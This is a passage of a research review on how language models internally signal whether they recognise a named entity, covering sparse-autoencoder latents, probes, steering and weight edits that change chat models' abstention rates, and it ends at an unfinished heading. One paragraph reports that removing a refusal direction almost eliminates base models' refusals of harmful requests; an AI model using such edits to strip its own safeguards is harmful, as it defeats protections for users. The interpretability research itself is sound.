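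Token count therefore helps a little, but the concentration measures scored about 0.95 or more on the same athletes. Writers and musicians give a cleaner comparison because their famous and invented names have almost the same number of tokens. Token count was no better than guessing for these groups (0.50–0.51), yet the concentration measures still scored 0.95–0.98.

Invented names may also look odd in ways that token count doesn't measure. To rule out this explanation, Brzezinka compared famous names with obscure real ones. The AUROC was 0.96–1.00, as high as with invented names. For athletes in the two larger models, token count was close to chance here (0.518). This is good evidence that the models' activity reflects more than the artificial look of invented names.

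The comparison between obscure and invented names is less clear. If the signal measured only familiarity, it should barely separate them, because the models know almost nothing about either. But the concentration measures reached 0.70–0.82 for athletes. The lowest value is about what shuffled labels produce, while the highest is well above it. Brzezinka treats the range as an upper limit on the effect of a name's form, since the models may have seen some of the obscure athletes. That limit applies only to the concentration measures. Probes separated the same names with an AUROC of 0.82–0.91, so a probe trained on famous and invented names could rely considerably more on their form.

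In the later dataset of 1,440 entities, Brzezinka matched the invented names to the real ones by token count. A classifier given only short letter sequences from each name still reached an AUROC of 0.786. Probes on the largest model of each family scored 0.859–0.934, so they use information that such a classifier cannot find. But 0.786 is not an upper limit for spelling cues, because a language model has read far more names than a small classifier and may represent subtler signs that a name is made up.

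Invented names are a smaller problem for the SAE latents, because Ferrando and colleagues selected the latents using real entities from Wikidata. Some of their examples are also evidence against the idea that the latents detect odd names. The unknown-entity latent fires on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player with two ordinary names, while the known-entity latent fires on "LeBron James", whose first name is rare. Unknown entities in Wikidata could still have longer or rarer names on average, and a token-count baseline for each of the four entity types would show how much this matters.

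### Misspelt names

The misspelled name "Michael Joordan" also activates the unknown-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B, but this result is harder to interpret. The latent may be responding to the strange spelling or to a failure to recognise the player. Asking the model which team Michael Joordan played for would help distinguish the two. If it named the Chicago Bulls while the latent was active, the latent would be marking the name as unknown even though the model could recall a fact about the player.

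Some models do connect misspellings with the right entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across many prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same under most misspellings of his name. The top neurons for the FBI and Paris also stayed the same across changes between acronym and full name and between languages. However, the paper shows each kind of change on only one example, and such neurons were much less stable in other model families.

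A neuron that responds to Obama has a different function from a latent that marks any unfamiliar name, so a misspelling of his name could activate the neuron in an early layer and still produce an "unknown" signal several layers later. A researcher could test this by measuring both in the same model on misspellings ranging from one wrong letter to an unrecognisable name. An "unknown" latent that responds to odd spelling should fire about equally on the misspelt names of celebrities and strangers, whereas one that responds to a lack of recognition should fire less on the celebrities' names.

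The right response to a name that nearly matches a famous one also depends on the task. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, changed the names of 995 public figures by one edit and asked three commercial chat models about the altered names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 linked the altered name to the famous person in 66% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95%. The prompt had a field for reporting such resemblances, which probably made the models more likely to look for them.

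In another task, the models had to label a person's occupation, age and country from a short text that mentioned none of them. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the remembered occupation 17% of the time when the text contained the famous person's exact name, but supplied remembered labels only about 1% of the time when it contained a near-miss name. The other two models never did so with either kind of name. Wang and Song measured answers, not activations, but their results show that a model can notice that a name resembles a famous one without treating the two names as the same person. If Gemma 2 2B behaves similarly, it would not be a mistake for an unknown-entity latent to activate on "Michael Joordan", because the name could belong to someone else.

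### The language of the question

A probe trained on activations at the end of a prompt may depend on the question as well as the entity, as the effect of question wording for Polish cities showed. Brzezinka tested this in four Bielik models and two Gemma 4 models by changing "Kim jest …?" to "Who is …?" while keeping the Polish name. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe on questions in one language and tested it on questions in the other, at the same layer and without further training.

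On the same entities, the probes kept 96–101% of their original AUROC for famous against invented names, and 92–100% for famous against obscure ones. But each probe had been trained on these names, so it could have learned something specific to "Robert Lewandowski" and detected it again in the English prompt. The high scores therefore don't establish that the probes are almost completely independent of the question's language.

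The results changed when Brzezinka tested the probes across languages on entities they had not seen. The Bielik probes kept 98–100% of the AUROC they achieved on such entities within one language, but the Gemma 4 probes kept only 74–93%. These percentages understate the loss because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If a probe scored 0.95 within one language, keeping 74% would leave it at 0.70, and a probe that only guessed would still keep 53%.

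In Gemma 4, the direction that separates names after a Polish question only partly matches the one that works after an English question. Difficulty with Polish questions doesn't explain the mismatch, since probes trained and tested on English questions did no better than those trained and tested on Polish ones. The names stayed Polish throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal survives when the name itself changes, as from "Warszawa" to "Warsaw".

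Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, translated whole questions, but most of their results concern false premises rather than unfamiliar names. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" falsely assumes that Google released it, and is matched with the same question about OpenAI. A probe trained on English questions in Qwen2.5-7B was 89% accurate in English. In Khmer, the language it transferred to least well of the eight, it was 79% accurate at the layer where transfer worked best.

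Much of the loss between languages came from a shift in the average vector. Xiao and colleagues corrected for this by moving every vector from the new language by the difference between the two averages:

$$
x' = x + (\mu_{\text{training language}} - \mu_{\text{new language}})
$$

This improved accuracy considerably without retraining the probe. Fitting a full linear map between the languages nearly closed the remaining gap. A shift in the average can lower accuracy by pushing scores across a fixed cut-off, but it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Some of the drop from 89% to 79% might therefore not appear in an AUROC. The losses that Brzezinka found in Gemma 4 are losses of AUROC, so such a shift can't have caused them.

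In a small informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, posted on a web forum, the author took features that were active in a prompt about Michael Jordan but not in a matching prompt about an invented player, and added them to the second prompt. In English, adding them at twice their usual strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. In Arabic, adding features from an Arabic prompt at their usual strength raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%, but adding them at twice that strength lowered it to 5.2%.

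Stronger steering in Arabic produced German, Spanish and Polish words. The author suggests that the features overlap between languages, although a badly disrupted model might produce such words anyway. The experiment used only a few prompts, and its features were specific to Jordan, so it provides little evidence on whether the known-entity and unknown-entity latents, which Ferrando and colleagues selected in English, would work in other languages.

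### Popularity

If a signal measures familiarity, it should be stronger for a national celebrity than for a minor writer. Brzezinka tested this by training a probe to separate the most popular 30% of the real entities from invented names. Brzezinka then used the probe to score all the real entities and calculated the rank correlation between these scores and Wikipedia page views. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures put the entities in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation across athletes, cities, writers and musicians was 0.57 in Bielik 11B but only 0.09 in Gemma 4 12B.

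Model size doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3 rose only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 14 billion, while the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion, reached 0.35. Training on Polish text is a better explanation. Brzezinka could test it on two models from the PLLuM family, which other developers had made by further pretraining existing models in Polish.

| Original model | Correlation | Version with further Polish pretraining | Correlation |
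|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.102 | PLLuM 12B | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.193 | PLLuM 8B | 0.359 |

The correlation rose by about 0.17 in both cases, with the architecture, tokenizer and size unchanged. The developers also trained the PLLuM models to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the extra Polish text. Still, instruction training alone seems unlikely to make a probe's score follow the popularity of minor Polish musicians.

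The low correlation in Gemma 4 12B again raises the concern that the probe responds to the form of names. On held-out entities, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.871, but its scores hardly differed between celebrities and people whose pages almost nobody reads. Gemma 4's training data may have included a Polish Wikipedia page about each of these people, from which the model learned that they exist. Alternatively, the probe may be detecting features that real Polish names share, regardless of who bears them. Testing the probe on real entities from after the model's training data ended would help decide between these explanations.

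The choice of entities also affects the size of the correlation. In a pilot on 336 famous and obscure entities from the earlier dataset, Brzezinka found an average correlation of 0.75 across six models. Few entities in that set fall between the two extremes, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

### Exposure or knowledge

Unlike the other rival explanations, popularity is closely connected to knowledge, because models learn about an entity from text that mentions it and popular entities appear in more text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* tests this link experimentally.

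This 2026 paper compares models further pretrained on Persian text that either included or left out the subjects of the test questions. For subjects with 100,000 to a million mentions, the models scored 73% when the text included them and 49% when it didn't. Models trained without the subjects in Persian had to rely on what they had learned in English, and did better on entities that English text mentions often.

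On one view, a model comes to know an entity through exposure, so a signal of that knowledge should track popularity. Because the model can't check its memory against Wikidata, a signal of how often a name appeared in training may be its best internal evidence that it can recall facts about the entity. Correcting a latent's score for popularity would then remove much of what the latent is supposed to measure, while correcting for token count would not.

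The opposing argument is that frequent exposure to a name differs from knowing the entity, which Ferrando and colleagues define as being able to recall facts about it. A name can appear thousands of times in match reports, cast lists or bibliographies that reveal almost nothing about the person. A latent that measured exposure would fire on such a name even if the model couldn't answer any questions about that person. It would still do well on the Wikidata dataset, because the model also tends to know facts about the entities mentioned most often. The difference would matter to anyone using the latent to predict whether the model will answer correctly, because popularity alone is an imperfect predictor.

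Existing experiments don't fully separate knowledge of an entity from exposure to its name. When Gottesman and Geva trained a model on paragraphs about an entity, their probe's score rose along with the model's accuracy, but the paragraphs supplied both new facts and repeated mentions of the name. Their probe predicted accuracy much better than page views did, which suggests that the vectors contain more than popularity. But page views are only a rough stand-in for what a model has read, so a precise count of mentions in the training data might have come closer to the probe's performance.

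A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of a model on text containing the same invented names, with each name appearing equally often in both sets. One set would contain short biographies, and the other would contain lists and passing mentions with no usable facts. If the known-entity latent became equally active in both copies, it would be measuring exposure to the names. If it became active mainly in the copy trained on biographies, the claim that it tracks whether the model can recall facts would be much stronger.

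## Carrying the latents from a base model to its chat model

Ferrando and colleagues found both latents in base models, but chat training changes the weights. Applying the latents to a chat model therefore depends on three claims: the base model's SAE still describes the chat model's vectors, the latents still separate known from unknown names, and adding their directions changes whether the chat model answers. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, because a latent could still fire on obscure names in a chat model that never declines a question.

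### Reusing the base model's dictionary

An SAE trained on a base model often works on the chat model as well. Researchers can check this by replacing the chat model's vector at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. On the usual scale, 100% means no harm and 0% means as much harm as setting the vector to zero. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, an SAE trained on the base model scores 98.9% and one trained on the chat model scores 99.0%. But the base SAE captures 61% of the variation in the chat model's vectors, compared with 69% for the chat SAE, and uses 126 active latents per token instead of 101. The base SAE also fails on the few tokens with extremely large vectors, such as the marker that opens a text, so these figures exclude them.

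The first-generation Gemma 2B is an exception. Chat training changed its weights more than usual, and an SAE trained on the base model does not transfer to the chat model. This is weak evidence about Gemma 2 2B, a later model, but it means transfer needs to be checked for each model.

A good average reconstruction score would not show that the entity latents still work in the chat model, because the unknown-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B fires so rarely that its failure would barely affect the average. Che and Li's AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745 are more relevant, since they were measured in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the base model's dictionary and labels. They show that the latents still separate known from unknown names after chat training. Without the same measurement in the base model, it is unclear whether the latents do this less well than before.

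Searching an SAE trained on the chat model itself would be cleaner. Gemma Scope has none for the Gemma 2 2B chat model, but it does cover three layers of the 9B chat model. Ferrando and colleagues used those SAEs to look for latents that signal wrong answers, not latents that mark entities as known or unknown. Heindrich and colleagues came closer with their latents for actors' names in a chat version of Gemma 2, but they tested only that type of entity. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for chat models, so a search over several entity types is now possible on Gemma 3.

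### Steering the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents affect what a chat model says. They turned their sentence completions into questions and put 100 about unknown entities of each type to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a reply as an abstention if it contained one of several common phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. The unmodified model abstained on some questions about every type of entity. They then steered the model with each latent at the entity token and at the tokens that close the user's message.

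Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model abstain on almost every question, whatever the type. It also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced abstentions only slightly. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about the made-up player Wilson Brown, but the model steered with this latent invented an answer. Che and Li repeated the steering with the unknown-entity latent in 2026, and abstention again rose substantially but did not get close to 100%.

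These edits are very large. Ferrando and colleagues used a validation set to choose the strength $\alpha$, and settled on values from 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector at those layers. Suppose the original vector $x$ has length $r$ and lies at right angles to the latent's direction $d$, which has length 1. Then

$$
\lVert x + 2r\,d \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + 4r^2} \approx 2.24\,r
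$$

Later layers rescale the vector to a standard size before using it, so everything the model had stored at that token shrinks to 1/2.24, or about 45%, of its usual strength. With the name's signal this weak, the model might well reply that it can't find the player. To control for this, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. These weaken the original contents by a similar amount, so any abstentions beyond the random average must come from the direction of the latent being tested.

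Ferrando and colleagues also show how the strength of steering changes the replies to a question about where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. He is an unknown entity for Gemma 2 2B.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Reply, summarised | Abstains? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Born in Berlin, Germany | No |
| 100 | Born in Germany | No |
| 200 and 300 | No access to real-time information | Yes |
| 400 | Couldn't find any information about him | Yes |
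| 500 | He is a professional soccer player | No |
| 600 | Unable to give details of his birthplace | Yes |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of the name | Unclear |
| 800 to 1,000 | "Leo Barnhart" is a professional soccer player | No |
| 1,100 | Links "Leo Barnhart" with baseball | No |
| 1,200 | No access to real-time information | Yes |

Without steering, the model gives a confident birthplace. At 100 it drops the city but keeps the country, and at 200, half the strength used in the main experiment, it abstains. But stronger steering does not always make it more cautious. At 500, inside the chosen range, it says Barnhorst is a soccer player. From 700 upwards, its replies mostly open with a stray character or word fragment, which suggests that the edit is damaging the text. One question isn't enough to establish how common such reversals are, but the near-total abstention in the main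 experiment suggests that they are rare at 400 to 550.

The latents also shifted Gemma 2 2B's answers when Ferrando and colleagues asked it directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. They compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Without steering, the scores favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent moved the scores for known entities towards "No", and steering with the known-entity latent moved those for unknown entities slightly further towards "Yes". In a separate test, steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced later layers' attention to the entity, even when the entity was known.

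### Removing the direction from the weights

Steering shows what happens when a model has far too much of a direction. Ferrando and colleagues also tried the opposite, an edit called weight orthogonalization that stops the model from producing the direction at all:

$$
W_{\text{out}}^{\text{new}} = W_{\text{out}} - W_{\text{out}}\,d^{\top} d
$$

Here $d$ is the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction, written as a row of length 1, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is any matrix whose output goes into the residual stream. The formula turns each row $w$ of the matrix into $w - (w \cdot d)\,d$, which removes the part of the row that points along $d$. In two dimensions, take $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w = (5, 0)$. The dot product is 3, so the new row is

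$$
(5, 0) - 3\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)
$$

This row is orthogonal to $d$, since $3.2 \times 0.6 - 2.4 \times 0.8 = 0$. After this step is applied to every such matrix, no attention block or MLP can write along $d$ at any token.

The edited chat model abstained far less often on unknown entities. In one respect this is better evidence than steering, because the edit removes something from the model rather than adding something that could overwhelm it. A general loss of information about the name also can't explain the drop, because it should make the model abstain more.

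But the edit affects nearly every token, even though the latent is active on fewer than 1% of them. Nearly every residual-stream vector has some component along $d$, and orthogonalization removes all of it. Many other latents in the dictionary must also overlap with $d$ and be slightly weakened, and some of those could matter for abstention. The ten random latents control for the steering but not for this edit, so the natural next step would be to orthogonalize the model against random latents as well.

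### Weaker results in larger models

Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with smaller effects, and Llama 3.1 8B showed only part of it. The chat version of Llama already abstained on most of the questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so Ferrando and colleagues added questions about known entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention and orthogonalization lowered it, but steering with the known-entity latent did not lower it. Lack of room can't explain this last result, because the model already abstained often enough for the rate to fall.

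In all three models, the unknown-entity latent is more powerful than the known-entity latent, although in Gemma 2 2B it is clearly the worse detector.

A direction fitted in a chat model can steer the model both ways. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) fitted one in the chat version of Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, without using a base model's dictionary. They wrote questions about real and invented entities in eight categories, including celebrities, airports, proteins and medical conditions. They recorded the layer 14 activations at the last token of each prompt, kept only a sparse set of components, and computed a direction from the difference between the real and invented groups.

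When asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist, the unmodified model listed headaches and facial pain. Steering it one way along the direction made it reply that there was no such disorder, while steering it the other way made it invent different symptoms. Steering with a direction taken from the celebrity questions alone also reduced made-up answers in the other categories. At moderate strength, this left answers about real entities largely intact, but at extreme strength the model denied knowing about them too.

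This direction probably differs from the known-entity latent. When Ardoin and colleagues fitted their detector on questions that need no knowledge of the entity, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is, it did little better than chance on the original questions. If the direction recorded only whether the name was familiar, changing the questions should have made little difference. At the end of a prompt, a chat model seems to combine the name with what the user wants to know about it, and perhaps with a tendency to decline. That would help explain why this direction controls replies both ways while Llama's known-entity latent does not, although the two experiments also differ in model, position and method.

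### Models that recognise names but don't abstain

Probes separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly in all four Bielik chat models. Yet of the 2,520 answers Brzezinka collected from these models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, only two were refusals, both from the largest model, and one was hedged. The rest were plain assertions, including made-up biographies of invented athletes.

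The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may discourage a model from admitting ignorance but doesn't rule out abstention. Gemma 4 12B received the same prompts and, out of 42 athletes in each group, declined in all five sampled answers for 24 invented athletes, 28 obscure ones and 7 famous ones. Brzezinka attributes the difference between Gemma and the Bielik models to how their developers tuned them. It would be useful to check this with a prompt that invites the Bielik models to say when they are unsure, since the same instruction can affect one model more than another.

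The later dataset of Polish entities graded by popularity gave a similar split. Gemma 4 12B refused in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities and 246 of 400 about invented ones. Brzezinka found no refusals in 1,600 answers from each of Bielik 11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM 12B. All four models carry information that separates real from invented names, including the three that never refused.

Gemma 4's abstentions don't depend only on familiarity either. It declined in 58% of its answers about real athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities, even though the dataset includes places whose pages few people read. Brzezinka interprets this as a tendency to be cautious about people's biographies, in addition to the effect of what the model knows. Some of the gap could also arise because safe answers are easier to give about cities. For example, "a village in Poland"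 is correct for most Polish villages.

The famous athletes that Gemma 4 declined to describe were mostly those with the weakest familiarity signal. The signal separated them from the other famous athletes with an AUROC of 0.955, though this figure is rough because there were only a handful of refusals. Among obscure and invented athletes, the same signal predicted refusals little better than guessing (AUROC about 0.6), while activity in the last few layers predicted them with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98. Gemma 4 seems to register familiarity about halfway to two-thirds of the way through the network and to determine whether to decline much later, with other information contributing in between.

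### Moving Gemma 4 along a familiarity direction

Brzezinka then steered Gemma 4 12B to see whether familiarity could change its refusals. The direction was the difference of means between famous athletes and all the others, taken at the end of the prompt at layer 30 and scaled to length 1. The edit at each position was

$$
h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert_2}{\sqrt{3840}}\,d
$$

where $h$ is the residual-stream vector and 3,840 is the number of entries in it. Negative values of $\alpha$ make a name look less familiar and positive values make it look more familiar.

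| Athletes | Declined without steering | Less familiar ($\alpha = -24$) | More familiar ($\alpha = 8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Obscure | 81% | not reported | 0% |
| Invented | 64% | not reported | 0% |

The unsteered refusal rates are a little higher than the counts above because they come from one answer per athlete, generated by always taking the most likely next token, while the counts include only athletes the model declined to describe all five times. Steering reduced refusals for the obscure and invented athletes combined from 73% to zero, and Gemma 4 wrote fluent biographies for all of them.

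The strengths are on a different scale from those in the Gemma 2 experiment. Since $\sqrt{3840}$ is about 62, a setting of −24 adds a vector about 39% as long as $h$, and a setting of 8 adds one about 13% as long. Ferrando and colleagues added one about twice as long as $h$. Gemma 4 therefore responded fully in both directions to a much smaller change at each token. But Brzezinka added the vector at every position, including the tokens of the answer as the model wrote it, so the edit could influence the output at many more points.

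Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal in Polish. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, automatic checks flagged every answer steered by a random direction as empty, repetitive, not in Polish or a jumble of words, but flagged none of the answers steered by the familiarity direction. These results rule out the idea that any large disturbance makes Gemma 4 decline to answer. They are weaker evidence that familiarity in particular is responsible, because a direction for popularity, or for how natural a Polish name looks, might also produce refusals.

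Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it, which could exaggerate the effect. A direction computed from some of the athletes separated the rest about as well (0.800 against 0.802), so it isn't specific to particular names. However, this checked only detection, and Brzezinka did not repeat the steering on new athletes.

A second direction, from layer 44, came from the difference between two groups of obscure and invented athletes, those Gemma 4 declined to describe and those it described anyway. Pushing against it cut refusals about these athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing along it added only 5 to 7 percentage points and had no effect for famous athletes. The two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.14, so in Gemma 4 recognising a name and declining to answer are mostly distinct, though familiarity tends modestly to oppose refusal.

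*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a refusal direction in a small model into SAE latents. Most of them concern style, such as hedging, official politeness and apology. Only one produces the opening word of the refusal, and it is the part of the direction that has the causal effect. The dictionary has no latent that marks an answer as invented. Latents like these relate to how a chat model words a refusal, and they would not help tell an obscure footballer from a famous one.

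### Whether chat training repurposed the latents

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. Part of this is well supported. The SAEs and the labels come from base models, so the distinction between known and unknown entities existed before chat training. In Gemma 2 2B, it remains afterward, and adding or removing the unknown-entity direction changes how often the chat model abstains.

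There is a precedent in how models refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding a direction taken from the chat model's activations made the base model refuse more, and removing it almost eliminated the base model's refusals. Chat training seems to have strengthened something already present in these two models. The base version of LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the requests, but removing the direction did not stop it from refusing.

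Kissane and colleagues chose LLaMA 1 because its training data predates ChatGPT. Newer base models may have been trained on chatbot transcripts, or even on instructions written for chat training, which would blur the line between base and chat models. If that data includes examples of abstention, a link between unfamiliar names and phrases like "I don't have information about" could come from pretraining. Chat training would then have strengthened an existing link rather than given the latent a new use. A simple check would be to steer the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity latent and see whether it also starts to write that it doesn't know.

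The search method also favours the conclusion that chat training reused an existing mechanism, because a base model's dictionary can contain only features that the base model has. If chat training had created a new feature for unfamiliar names that caused most abstentions, this search could not have found it, and whatever it did find would still have looked like a reused mechanism. Crosscoders avoid this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this lets researchers track which concepts shift and which emerge during further training. A crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B could show whether the chat model has features for unfamiliar names that the base model lacks.

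It is also unclear how chat training would have connected familiarity to abstention. An unfamiliar name might trigger abstention, or the model might abstain by default on questions about entities, with recognition of the name suppressing that default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* cites work from 2025 in support of the second arrangement, in which a model invents an answer when the default is suppressed by mistake. Adding the known-entity latent should then make a model much more willing to answer, but it had only a slight effect in Gemma 2 2B and none in Llama. Moving along Gemma 4's familiarity direction did make that model much more willing to answer, but this doesn't distinguish between the two arrangements, because it adds the signal for known names and removes the signal for unknown ones at the same time.

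The models that never abstain are perhaps the best evidence that the link between recognizing an unfamiliar name and abstaining has to be learned. Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM all register unfamiliar names but answer anyway, so the signal alone does not produce abstention, and something in Gemma 4's training must have linked the two. This fits the idea that training repurposed an existing signal, but it doesn't show which of the model's several familiarity signals was used. For Gemma 2 2B, the evidence that training used these two latents comes from steering at twice the norm of the residual stream and from an edit to every layer. Neither experiment shows that the latents' ordinary activity has much influence on whether the model abstains.

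## Testing whether the chat model uses the latents

Adding a large amount of a latent's direction can make a model abstain even if the latent plays little part in its ordinary abstentions, because an edit that large can affect later computations that the latent's usual values don't. Steering therefore shows that researchers can control abstention through the latent. To show that the model uses the latent, they would have to show that abstention depends on the latent's values on ordinary questions.

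Che and Li designed their study around this difference. They distinguish four claims about a feature: it tracks a concept (association), editing it can change behavior (control), its ordinary values are enough to produce the behavior (sufficiency), and the model's own computation depends on it (use). They tested all four on the two published latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The association claim held, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745.

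### Scoring the published steering again

Che and Li asked the model 400 questions about unknown entities, 100 for each entity type. They steered with the unknown-entity latent at a strength of 400, from the entity token to the end of the prompt. Abstentions rose from 132 (33.0%) to 316 (79.0%), an increase of 46.0 percentage points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5). The increase ranged from 42 points for songs to 52 for films. Steering changed 197 answers to abstentions and 13 abstentions to answers.

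The string matching that Ferrando and colleagues used would have counted 369 of the steered replies (92.3%) as abstentions, which is closer to their original result. Che and Li instead used a language model, which counted a reply as an abstention only if it gave no substantive answer. The two methods counted nearly the same number of abstentions among the unsteered replies (130 and 132), so string matching is inaccurate mainly on steered text. Steered replies probably often include a stock phrase about lacking information but answer anyway. The language model's labels matched human labels well on a separate set of 574 replies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.94.

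### How far steering moves the latent

Each unit added along the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction raises its raw reading by about 0.2825, so a strength of 400 adds

$$
400 \times 0.2825 = 113
$$

On ordinary questions about unknown entities, the median reading at the entity token is 4.8, the 95th percentile is about 16, and the highest value in 400 questions is 31.7. Steering raises the median to 117.8, nearly four times that maximum.

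Che and Li then took 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the reading directly, at the entity token only. They used two target values, a high but natural one near the 95th percentile and the one that the published steering reaches.

| Reading at the entity token | Abstentions out of 400 | Change from unedited, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 148 (37.0%) | |
| Set to 15.5 | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 [−1.2, 4.2] |
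| Set to 117.8 | 196 (49.0%) | +12.0 |

The natural value barely changed how often the model abstained, while the extreme value raised abstention 10.5 points above the level seen with the natural value (interval 6.4 to 14.6).

The latent may have a weak effect at every value, which becomes visible only when the reading changes by a very large amount. The extreme target moved the median reading by about 112 units and added 12 points. If the effect were proportional, the natural target, which moved the median by about 10.7 units, would add 1.1 points, well within the measured interval. These figures can therefore be explained without a hidden pathway that switches on only at extreme readings.

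The extreme value also raised abstention much less than the published steering did, although both brought the latent to the same reading at the entity token. The published method edits every later token of the prompt too. The two question samples differ, but their abstention rates without editing are similar. This suggests that about three-quarters of the 46-point increase depends on editing tokens after the name, even though Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent for its behavior at the name.

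### Exchanging values between prompts

The dose experiment used the same target value for every question. In a closer test, Che and Li paired each known entity with an unknown one that they could ask about in the same way, and swapped the feature's values between the two prompts.

Let $c_K$ be the prompt about the known entity and $c_U$ the prompt about the unknown one, with $Z_K$ and $Z_U$ the feature's natural values on them. $Y(c,z)$ is 1 if the model abstains on prompt $c$ when the feature has value $z$, and 0 otherwise. The difference in abstention that needs explaining is

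$$
\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_U,Z_U) - Y(c_K,Z_K)\right]
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. Installation copies the unknown entity's value into the known entity's prompt, and removal does the reverse:

$$
\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_K,Z_U) - Y(c_K,Z_K)\right]}{\Delta}
\qquad
\rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_U,Z_U) - Y(c_U,Z_K)\right]}{\Delta}
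$$

An installation score of 1 would mean that the feature's value alone makes the model abstain as often on known entities as on unknown ones. A removal score of 1 would mean that removing the value eliminates the whole difference in abstention rates.

Rescue starts with an edit at an earlier layer that makes the model abstain less on unknown entities. The researchers leave that edit in place, restore the feature's original value at a later layer and measure how much of the abstention returns:

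$$
\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{edited}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_U,Z_U) - Y_{\text{edited}}\right]}
$$

If the earlier edit affects abstention only through the feature, the score should be close to 1. Che and Li treat installation as the measure of sufficiency and the larger of removal and rescue as the measure of use.

They ran the tests on the two latents and on the mean-difference directions they had fitted at layer 15 in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The raw counts for these two directions show where the scores come from.

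| Run | Gemma abstentions, out of 148 | Llama abstentions, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity, unedited | 45 | 120 |
| Known entity with the unknown entity's value | 56 | 280 |
| Unknown entity, unedited | 86 | 299 |
| Unknown entity with the known entity's value | 61 | 287 |
| Unknown entity after the earlier edit | 64 | 249 |
| The same, with the direction restored | 66 | 262 |

In Gemma, the natural difference is 86 − 45 = 41 abstentions. Installation produces 11 of them, for a score of 11/41 = 0.27. Removal eliminates 25, for a score of 25/41 = 0.61. The earlier edit removes 22 abstentions and restoring the direction brings back two, so the rescue score is 2/22 = 0.09.

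The next table gives the scores for both latents and both directions, with 95% intervals. Its last row is a comparison case from grammar.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 [−0.10, 0.34] | 0.07 [−0.12, 0.29] | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 [−0.15, 0.24] | 0.20 [0.00, 0.39] | not run |
| Mean-difference direction, Gemma | 0.27 [0.12, 0.42] | 0.61 [0.46, 0.77] | 0.09 [0.00, 0.23] |
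| Mean-difference direction, Llama | 0.89 [0.84, 0.95] | 0.07 [0.02, 0.12] | 0.26 [0.12, 0.40] |
| Subject–verb agreement latents, Pythia | 0.95 [0.92, 0.97] | 0.95 [0.91, 0.98] | 0.88 [0.81, 0.93] |

All four intervals for the published latents include zero. When Che and Li inserted the unknown-entity latent's value in prompts about known entities, 13 answers became abstentions and 8 abstentions became answers, a net increase of 5 abstentions in 148 cases.

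Raising the known-entity latent on unknown entities had the largest of the four effects, lowering abstention by 5.4 points, with an interval that just reaches zero. On one account, which Itai and colleagues also cite, recognizing a name suppresses the model's default of abstaining. If the known-entity latent did this, raising it should make the model abstain less, and lowering it should make the model abstain more. Both effects went in the expected direction, but lowering the latent on known entities increased abstention by only 1.4 points (interval −4.1 to 6.8), so the evidence for the account is slight.

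### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

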